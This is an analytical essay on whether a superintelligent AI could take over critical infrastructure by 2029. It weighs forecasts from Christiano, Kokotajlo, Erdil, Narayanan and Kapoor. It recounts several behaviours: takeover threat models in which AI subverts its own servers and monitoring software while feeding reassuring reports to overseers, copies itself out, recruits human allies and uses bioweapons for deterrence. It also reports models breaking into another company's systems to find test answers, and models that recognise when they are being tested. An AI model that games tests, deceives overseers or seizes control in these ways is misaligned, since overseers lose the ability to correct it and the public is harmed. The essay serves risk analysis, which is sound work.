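# Would a Superintelligent System Take Over Infrastructure Within a Few Years? What the Evidence on AI Progress Shows

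## What the claim says and what would have to be true

An AI takeover is a hypothetical situation in which artificial intelligence systems, pursuing their own goals, decide what happens and people can no longer stop them. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, as CBS News recalled in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Predictions that give a date are newer. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, told a lecture audience that he saw a high risk of takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge as humans are today. Other researchers think this is decades away or doubt that it will happen. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words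 for different things, so it helps to define the terms before weighing the evidence.

Superintelligence means AI that does much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose petition seeks to halt work on such systems, uses a very similar definition. Sanders and Casar's bill before the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term more broadly. It includes AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any AI that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Legislators may have good reason to define it that way, but the second criterion is useless for a forecast because any system that meets it can take over by definition. A forecast's definition should leave open whether a superintelligence could gain control of a power grid.

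An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps to finish a task. Unlike earlier generative AI, agents can directly affect the systems they connect to (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). For example, an agent with the right password could operate an electrical substation, while a chatbot can only explain how one works.

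Critical infrastructure covers the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, communications, transport, finance and data centres. Much of it is physical equipment run by operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. Email and payroll run on ordinary office networks, so an intruder who can read a power company's email does not necessarily control any of its switches.

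### Two clocks

The phrase "within a few years" conflates the time from today until a superintelligence exists with the time from its creation until it controls infrastructure.

Most public forecasts, including the three below, are about when advanced AI will arrive, not how long a superintelligence would then need to gain control of a power grid. CBS News reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told readers to expect superintelligence in one to ten years, and that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

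Opinions differ even more on how long a superintelligence would need to take over infrastructure once it exists. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, pointed out that an AI system wanting better technology might need substantial time, because some science requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks the bottleneck is very likely thinking itself, and allows for systems that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. If a superintelligence appeared in mid-2028 but needed five years to take control of the grid, the forecasts of its arrival in 2028 would be right, but the claim that it would take over infrastructure within a few years would still be wrong.

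The end of 2029 is a reasonable deadline for "a few years". Christiano's three years end in November 2029, and his statement covers the time until takeover, not just the time until the technology exists. Someone actually holds this version of the claim, and we will soon be able to check it. The deadline is still a little arbitrary, since a takeover in 2034 would make the claim wrong but would be no less serious.

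### Disruption, seizure and sustained operation

"Taking over" a power grid could mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

Disruption means stopping the power grid. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, so an attacker who trips enough breakers at a bad moment can black out a region without understanding much about how to run a grid. Seizure means controlling the grid against its owners' will, so that the AI system decides which districts get power and the utility's engineers can't override it. Sustained operation means keeping the grid running without its owners, which requires fuel deliveries, crews to repair lines after storms, and someone to build and install replacements for burned-out transformers.

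An AI system would not need robots to do all that. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI could use human labour, and a line crew might not know or care who signs its work orders. But the work would still have to continue for years. The AI's own data centres also need electricity, so a general blackout could hurt it too.

Evidence for one grade is weak evidence for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that support for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway, and that showing AI could cause severe disruption falls well short of showing a permanent loss of human control. It uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

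*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition of "loss of control" from Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The definition makes a similar distinction. AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For a grid, "extremely costly" might mean that the utility cuts its control systems off from every network and sends staff to work the substations by hand, with weeks of rationing. That would be a disaster, but the utility would regain control, so only the impossible case is a takeover.

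### Four links

For the claim to come true, four things have to hold:

1. **Arrival.** A superintelligent system exists early enough to leave time for the rest before the end of 2029.
2. **Seizure.** That system could take command of critical infrastructure if it tried.
3. **Holding.** It could keep command, and keep the infrastructure running, while people try to take it back.
4. **Motive.** It tries.

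Call these A, S, H and M. The probability that all four hold is

P(A, S, H, M) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(H | A, S) × P(M | A, S, H)

where the upright bar reads "given". So P(S | A) is the chance that a superintelligence could seize infrastructure in a world where one exists in time, which may be far higher than the chance that any AI available today could. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Someone who thinks arrival by 2029 very unlikely can therefore grant every other link and still reject the claim, whereas someone who believes it has to defend all four.

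Safety engineers have reasoned this way for half a century. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors that used event trees. These diagrams begin with a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branch wherever a safety system works or fails, with a probability on each branch. They also warn that the method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. That assumption is roughly true for a reactor but not for general-purpose AI.

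Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is the model for breaking down the takeover claim. It considers the risk of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The systems it describes make plans, understand what gaining power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. That is a lower bar than superintelligence. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

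| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
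| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later, and low-end and high-end inputs moved the original figure between about 1% and 40%. He asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly, and they shouldn't be reused for 2029, though the structure of the argument can be. In particular, the fourth premise could hold without the fifth if AI systems seized infrastructure and did great harm before people contained them, an outcome Carlsmith considers plausible.

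The estimated risk depends heavily on how optimistic the estimator is. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the argument and count the ways humanity might survive: science stalls, governments ban the research, the AI has tolerable goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. They compare these to four coin tosses in which a single head saves everyone. A pessimist who gives each coin a 10% chance of heads gets a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each coin a 90% chance gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in the chance of tails on each coin becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction.

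### When multiplying goes wrong

The standard objection is that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises gives a low number whatever the subject. Soares argues that anyone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, so Soares suspects that it results from the number of steps. His own off-the-cuff figures for the same six premises give about 69%.

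Part of the complaint is about correlation. If the early surprises in a chain come true, they probably share a cause that also makes the later ones more likely. For example, an AI system able to take command of a power grid from a utility's engineers, who know their equipment and have every reason to resist, has already shown much of the ability it would need to keep them out. So P(H | A, S) should be higher than an estimate of holding that doesn't assume the earlier steps. People make the same mistake when they multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards as if they were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a case in which all the safety techniques must fail at once, and the risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. A single weakness common to all the techniques would invalidate that figure.

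None of this invalidates the formula, since a product of properly conditional probabilities already allows for correlation. The problem is in how people estimate those probabilities. Carlsmith had warned that people find it hard to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true. He also replied to Soares that some claims do need their parts multiplied, such as the claim that a man will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats him.

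The other part of the complaint is that a chain describes one route, and there may be several. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses the standard terms. A model is conjunctive if every condition must hold, as in Carlsmith's, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough, as in Soares's. Extra routes add to the total probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for instance, sums the probabilities of two paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment, the second of which is open only when the first is not.

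At least two routes bypass the links above. Millions of AI systems of human ability, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, might do what one superintelligence could. Cappelen and colleagues call this "supernumerosity". AI could also gain control without seizing it, if utilities let it run more and more of the grid because it does so better, until no one remembers how to take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat such gradual dependence as a separate pathway, and add that delegation alone is not disempowerment while people can still reverse it.

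The product of the four links is therefore a lower bound, and how far the true figure lies above it is a matter of judgement. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that the routes missed by his own six premises account for more than half of the risk. With a deadline of 2029 rather than 2070, the slow route through dependence matters less because there is little time for it, and the route through many human-level systems matters more because it could happen before superintelligence exists.

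### What capability tests can reach

Measurements of what AI can do provide evidence on the first three links, though better evidence for some than others. For arrival, researchers can track capability over time and extrapolate. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For seizure, they can have agents try to break into test networks. Holding is harder to test because no laboratory exercise reproduces a government and a power company fighting for months to get their grid back. Even where good tests exist, Bengio and colleagues caution that pre-release evaluations often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world.

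Motive is a separate question from capability. A system's score on a hacking test gives no information about whether it would hack anyone without being told to, so Casper and colleagues list a system's propensities separately from its capabilities. The question of motive also has two parts, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats as separate claims. The first is that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human ones (misalignment), and the second is that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. A system could have a goal its developers never intended and still have no reason to take control of a power grid.

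Observing how AI systems behave gives limited evidence on both halves. The formula is about whether a system that could win would try, and presumably no system available for study so far could win. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for as long as openly seeking power was not worth the risk of detection. From outside, its good behaviour would look the same as that of an aligned system.

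## The case that takeover is likely within a few years

Christiano defended all four links in three lectures he gave in a personal capacity in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made today's chatbots possible. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee with the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

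### What Christiano's odds refer to

Under Christiano's definition of a takeover, even the US president would be no more able to stop the AI systems than a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Even if nobody died, he would regard the takeover as the end of human self-determination.

He called the risk of this within three years "high" but declined to put a number on it. He said any figure would be subjective, because there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count. He did say that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he thinks it stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

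Christiano was more willing to give numbers a week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had also given some in September, which Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) took from the website Gizmodo. The estimates cover several different events:

| Date (2026) | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
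| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None reported | 15% |
| 9 November | Takeover within three years | Realistic policies | "High" |
| 9 November | Takeover, no date given | Fastest possible development | About a coin flip |
| 16 November | Takeover within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
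| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | Nobody slows down | About one in three |

Christiano probably became somewhat more worried between September and November, and partly described the same worry in stronger words. A 15% chance of losing control of the world is a high risk by any ordinary standard, and the coin flip applies only to the fastest path, so neither November statement contradicts the September figures. Even among the one-year estimates, which are the easiest to compare, 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms.

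He says he changed his mind about one input, the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating. Two months before the lectures he put it at 50%, and by November he put it at about two in three, based on data he had little confidence in. If all of the danger came from this acceleration, that change alone would raise the risk from 15% to 20%.

The definitions may not match either. If an AI system escaped and killed thousands of people before the authorities stopped it, that would be a catastrophic loss of control but not a takeover, while a bloodless takeover might not count as a catastrophic loss of control. If the September phrase covered disasters that people eventually contain, Christiano's odds of an actual takeover were below 15% at the time, and his alarm has grown more than the numbers suggest. Infobae's account doesn't define the phrase, so I would not infer a trend from these figures.

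He said in the interview that if nobody slows down, the chance of superintelligence within a year is about 33% and the chance of takeover is significantly more than 10%. If takeover requires superintelligence, he must think a superintelligence that arrived that soon would have a better than 30% chance of trying to take control, seizing it and keeping it. Carlsmith's 2021 figures for roughly the same steps multiply to about 10%, though for less capable systems and a deadline of 2070.

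### Why he thinks it could happen so soon

Christiano said in the second lecture that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, 2026). Four years from the lecture is November 2030, about a year after the three-year window closes at the end of 2029. A takeover within that window would therefore be possible only if progress sped up or if fewer or less capable AI systems could take over.

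Christiano expects faster progress because the leading companies are trying to have AI do the research that improves AI. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years. To show the current pace, he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A year ago AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably, and now they do about 40%, Infobae reported. He also argued that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up similarly. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are also putting far more money and attention into it.

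The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Christiano told Patel that the data fit a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress in six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and came to a similar conclusion. They could not publish the results, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. It did not surprise Mowshowitz, because it matched both the public trend lines and what Anthropic's staff had been saying.

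Christiano used to expect all this much later. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI that could build a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy), and a 40% chance by 2040. He now says his most obvious forecasting mistake was expecting progress to be slower than it has been.

### From a training score to a government

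In Christiano's account, the motive for takeover comes from training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to want high scores, and on a hard enough task the surest way to get one may be to take control of whatever does the grading. A system that has done this then has a reason to stop people from undoing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models did part of this when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a security test. According to the introduction to the published lectures, the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the models didn't come to see humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

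Mowshowitz thinks many readers will disagree with Christiano about the step from such an incident to a takeover. He accepts Christiano's reasoning but lists ways the process could stop early. The system might collect its reward and go no further, it might assess the risk as too great, or people might notice in time.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström summarises a takeover scenario from the Patel interview that starts with hacking. A swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take control of "our entire Internet-based infrastructure" and later overthrow the US government. Häggström reports that Christiano finds it plausible for all of this to happen within six to twelve months, while stressing how uncertain the timing is.

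Internet-based infrastructure includes data centres and much of communications and finance. It doesn't obviously include a power station's turbine controls, which may be on a separate network. But Christiano's route to takeover doesn't have to start with the power grid. An AI system that controlled the data centres would have somewhere to run and a lot of planning capacity, and could try to take control of physical equipment later.

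The researcher Carl Shulman described a similar opening on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In his version, AI systems start with their own infrastructure, subverting the servers they run on and the software that monitors them. The people in charge keep receiving reassuring reports while the systems prepare.

An AI system might also use persuasion and politics. Christiano said that a system working against a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquistadors, small bands of men with better weapons who overthrew large empires. They also had many thousands of local allies who had their own quarrels with those empires. On this view, an AI system would not need to defeat a whole society if it could recruit part of it.

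Control over people and buildings also takes physical force. BetaKit reported that the systems Christiano has in mind could commandeer robots and other real-world infrastructure. That could include military drones, which already accept orders over a data link. Christiano told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it, even if it was clumsy in the physical world. Shulman suggested that AI could partly make up for a shortage of robots by directing unskilled workers through phones and headsets to do skilled work, while car factories switched to making robots.

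New weapons would help an AI system keep what it had taken. Shulman argued that an AI able to make biological weapons that could kill most people would have the same standing as the superpowers under mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. The AI could deter attacks without using the weapon, because a government considering an air strike on a data centre would have to weigh the risk of retaliation, much as it would with a nuclear-armed state. The AI would also have an advantage over human adversaries because biological weapons could not infect it.

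### Why people might not just shut it down

Christiano gave several reasons why turning the machines off, the obvious response, is harder than it sounds. Most of them concern people rather than technology.

A shutdown drastic enough to work would need broad public support, and an AI system could make it unclear what was going on. Ordinary people, he said, might not know whether AI was causing the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. If a president ordered the country's data centres to close while half the public believed the emergency was a pretext, some of those people would sincerely resist the order without the AI system having to control them.

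Dependence on AI increases the risk, because companies and countries that stop using it fall behind those that continue. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others to stop first. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also thinks that a company whose own systems had been compromised might be unable to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive the attempt.

Christiano thinks security at the leading companies is too weak to prevent a very powerful model, or the techniques for building one, from leaking or being stolen. If China obtained either, the United States might conclude that further development was unsafe when stopping would let China take the lead. Gibbs reported that Christiano ranked this among the most likely routes to disaster.

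For these reasons he wants developers to slow down before the danger is obvious. Gibbs quotes him as saying, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." Slowing down would mean not training the next generation of larger models, such as a GPT-7, until companies and governments have the security and oversight they would need to stop later. The odds he gives therefore depend partly on whether developers follow this advice.

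### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is the best-known account of where the labour to keep infrastructure running might come from. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three other authors. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to speed up work on the next.

In the AI 2027 scenario, coding is automated first. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that programs better than the best human. AI 2027 estimates that this makes algorithmic progress only about four times faster, because experiments still need scarce chips and programming is just one part of research.

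By September 2027 a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its human researchers can no longer follow the work in detail. They find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. A committee must then decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

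The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows down, and people rebuild the system in a form they can supervise. In the other, the committee continues, and around the end of 2027 Agent-4 designs a superintelligent successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

In AI 2027, the takeover requires no fighting after that. Agent-5 is useful, persuasive and apparently loyal, so the government gives it more and more to run during 2028. The rivalry with China justifies special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual permits. AI 2027 bases its production figures on the car industry. American plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that output could reach about a million robots a month after a year or so with superintelligent planners and experienced human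 workers. It cites the conversion of US car plants to build bombers in the Second World War as a precedent.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that actually serves their own interests. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to further building, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

By the definition used here, the takeover happens well before the killing, when people lose the ability to stop Agent-5 at some point in 2028 or 2029. Most people don't notice. The takeover therefore meets the 2029 deadline, even though the catastrophe comes later. Sustained operation, the hardest of the three grades of control for an intruder, becomes the easiest for Agent-5, because it learns to run the factories with its owners' approval before it acts against them. But the scenario depends on governments and companies continuing to cooperate for a year or two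 after superintelligence arrives.

### Kokotajlo and Hinton in late 2026

Kokotajlo still holds most of this view. In a November 2026 discussion that Patel hosted (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a probability above 50% that a rapid burst of AI-driven progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and names 2028 and 2029 as the alternatives. After that he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. Today's weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of training data, would then disappear fairly quickly, leaving AI systems that learn flexibly from any kind of experience.

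Kokotajlo corrected Patel for introducing him as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. He claims that people will probably lose control, and that misaligned AI systems will be "running the show in a couple years", unless the companies slow down substantially. His estimate of more than 50% is therefore a forecast of arrival, and his forecast of takeover is conditional, much like Christiano's coin flip.

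Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and hosts the lecture series, told the Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Freedom Bunker reported that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, until he heard Christiano say it might happen in the next 18 months. Hinton called that "terrifying" and said he would pass it on to the European Union's leaders at their summit in Dublin that Friday.

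By his own account, Hinton got the 18 months from Christiano, so his change of mind shows that Christiano can persuade a very knowledgeable listener but doesn't add an independent estimate. The figure also concerns whether AI systems could take over, not whether they would choose to. A month before the lectures, Christiano had spoken of a "real chance", over six to 18 months, of AI systems that humanity could hardly defeat if they chose to fight (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*).

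Hinton argues more generally that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compares human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He puts the risk that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, without giving a date.

### What the view has to assume

Christiano, Kokotajlo and Shulman differ on details, but a takeover before the end of 2029 needs most of the following to be true:

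1. **AI takes over AI research soon.** Kokotajlo's likeliest year is 2027. If it happened only in late 2029, almost no time would remain for the other steps.
2. **Automated research speeds up progress a great deal.** The gains have to continue for long enough to produce superintelligence, even though the supply of chips grows much more slowly than the supply of AI researchers.
3. **The resulting abilities are broad.** A system that improved by doing research in a data centre must also be good at hacking, persuasion, strategy and engineering, or learn them quickly.
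4. **Some systems want control, and tests miss it.** Christiano notes that models can already recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result might mean little.
5. **The copies work together.** A swarm of millions is dangerous only if its members don't report one another to the humans in charge.
6. **People respond too slowly.** Companies keep racing, their security stays weak, and governments fail to agree on a shutdown while one would still work.
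7. **The AI can get physical work done.** Robots or people have to maintain its data centres and their power supply.

In *AI 2027*, the owners hand over their infrastructure, so the AI doesn't have to break into a defended power grid, but it does have to keep their trust while the robot factories are being built. Christiano's faster route avoids that wait, but requires the AI to win an open conflict while nearly all the workers who can repair power lines are still human.

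## The case that it will take much longer or will not happen

The main sceptics have different reasons for doubting that AI will control infrastructure by the end of 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to automate all work eventually, but doubts that better software alone can do this within three years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI gains power only as fast as people put it to use, which takes decades. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, thinks the idea of a takeover comes from the movies.

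### Erdil: better software is not enough

Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano to one idea, the software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems that are good at AI research get more progress than people could out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. That progress yields better AI systems, which get still more out of the same resources. To produce superintelligence quickly, this loop has to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stops. In the November discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, and that the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate.

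AI already helps to build AI, but a fixed supply of chips may limit how long this feedback loop can continue. Suppose AI agents made a company's researchers a hundred times faster at having ideas and writing code. The company would still have to train models to find out which ideas worked, and it would have no more chips than before. Once the agents had made the easy improvements, they would have to wait for more chips, and chip factories take years to build.

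Data can run short in the same way. An AI can invent math problems to practice on and check its own answers, but it can't invent an accurate record of how a line crew restored power after a particular storm. Physical work also needs machines, which companies have to manufacture. If AI can't rapidly improve itself through software alone, it will automate the economy only as fast as companies can build the chips, collect the data and install the equipment.

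In an earlier discussion with Matthew Barnett for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil also argued for caution because AI had improved much faster at mathematics and coding than at acting independently, using common sense and doing routine physical tasks. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Tasks people find effortless, such as crossing a cluttered room, are often the hardest for machines. One explanation is that these abilities evolved over a very long time, so they are more complex than they feel.

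His median forecast for full automation is now 2040. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, he defended an estimate of about 30 years for AI to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely, which would be the mid-2050s. The two forecasts may not cover exactly the same work, but his estimate has moved about fifteen years earlier in less than two years. After a change that large, it could easily change again, so I would give more weight to his reasons than to the date.

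Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027 that people can soon check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If Erdil is right, robots will still be limited to simple jobs at the end of 2027, and an AI would need human crews to keep a power grid running for most of the next two years.

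The two men disagree less than their labels suggest. Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both say that a 20% chance and a 50% chance of such an upheaval are not hugely different, and that either is high enough that society needs a workable plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Erdil, however, thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

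Erdil's odds cover only the arrival of superintelligence, the first of the four links, so his odds of a takeover must be lower. Christiano's November figures imply a roughly 30% chance that a superintelligence arriving very soon would take control. Multiplying that by Erdil's 10% to 20% gives a 3% to 6% chance of takeover within three years, compared with the 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control that Christiano gave in September. Erdil might well reject the 30%, because he and Kokotajlo also disagree about how future AI systems would treat people. But even someone who accepts the 30% can think the claim is very probably wrong and still take it seriously.

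### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that he expects AI to transform cognitive work as earlier machines transformed physical work, but over decades.

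Their argument depends on separating capability, application and adoption. For example, a new model's ability to diagnose a failing transformer from sensor readings is a capability. Someone then has to build an application that works with a particular utility's sensors and that the utility's engineers can question. Adoption comes when the engineers change their maintenance schedule because of its advice. The utility might then redesign its substations and retrain its staff around the tool, which is the last and slowest step. A better model can appear overnight, but it does little to speed up the later steps.

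Electricity is the main historical example supporting a slower timeline. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers. These changes took about 40 years.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't let a system learn by making them. In a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But each round has to be safe enough for public roads, and the process took more than two decades. A utility has even less room for trial and error, since a bad experiment could black out a city.

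Newer measurements suggest that reliability is part of the problem. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, presented tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan's team counts an agent as reliable if it gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, knows when it has failed and fails in ways people can repair. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, it is nearly useless for running anything important.

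These arguments make a good case against the route in *AI 2027*, where governments and companies hand over their infrastructure within a year or two. They apply much less to Christiano's faster route, because an AI system that breaks into a control room doesn't need the utility to have approved it, retrained its staff or rewritten its procedures. It might not need to be very reliable either, if it can try many times and only has to succeed once. Slow adoption would still make it harder for the AI to hold what it had seized, because there would be fewer robots and automated plants for it to use.

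### Why intelligence is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but people have become far more powerful through better knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we are already superintelligent compared with our distant ancestors. They also think AI will add to human power as earlier tools did, so we should compare AI acting alone with people using AI.

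"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people using AI will keep up with AI systems in most work that matters. It treats chess as an exception because chess rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't. In many other tasks, it argues, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near that limit. The paper makes two testable predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading people to give to charity wouldn't count against the second prediction, since people often give willingly.

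In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI could take over only if its growing capability gave it power and that power led to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable AI will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They doubt that training models to behave well can be the main defence, and would put most of the safeguards in the systems around the model.

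Much of that protection doesn't depend on outsmarting the AI. A mechanical cut-off that software can't change will shut down a turbine that spins too fast, no matter who is controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that engineers already use, including automatic circuit breakers, backup components, audits, and giving each program only the access it needs. They also propose having simpler, more reliable AI systems monitor more capable ones, and designing actions so that people can reverse them.

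Many of these protections are themselves software, which is a weakness. Shulman's scenario begins with AI systems subverting this kind of software, so a monitoring system would have to withstand an attacker better at hacking than the people who built it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the control problem is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Their optimism about control therefore depends partly on their prediction about capability.

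Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer to the fear that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough not to. They argue that a company will not put a system in charge of anything important until it has done well at less important jobs, and that a system that ignored common sense would fail early. A deceptive system might still do well at those jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question.

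Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a probability on a takeover, for almost the same reason that Christiano calls his odds subjective, though he thinks they are still worth stating. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they think needs separate analysis. That is a significant gap here, since armed forces have weapons and strong reasons to adopt AI before their rivals do.

### What would break the framework

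In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. He takes the possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it.

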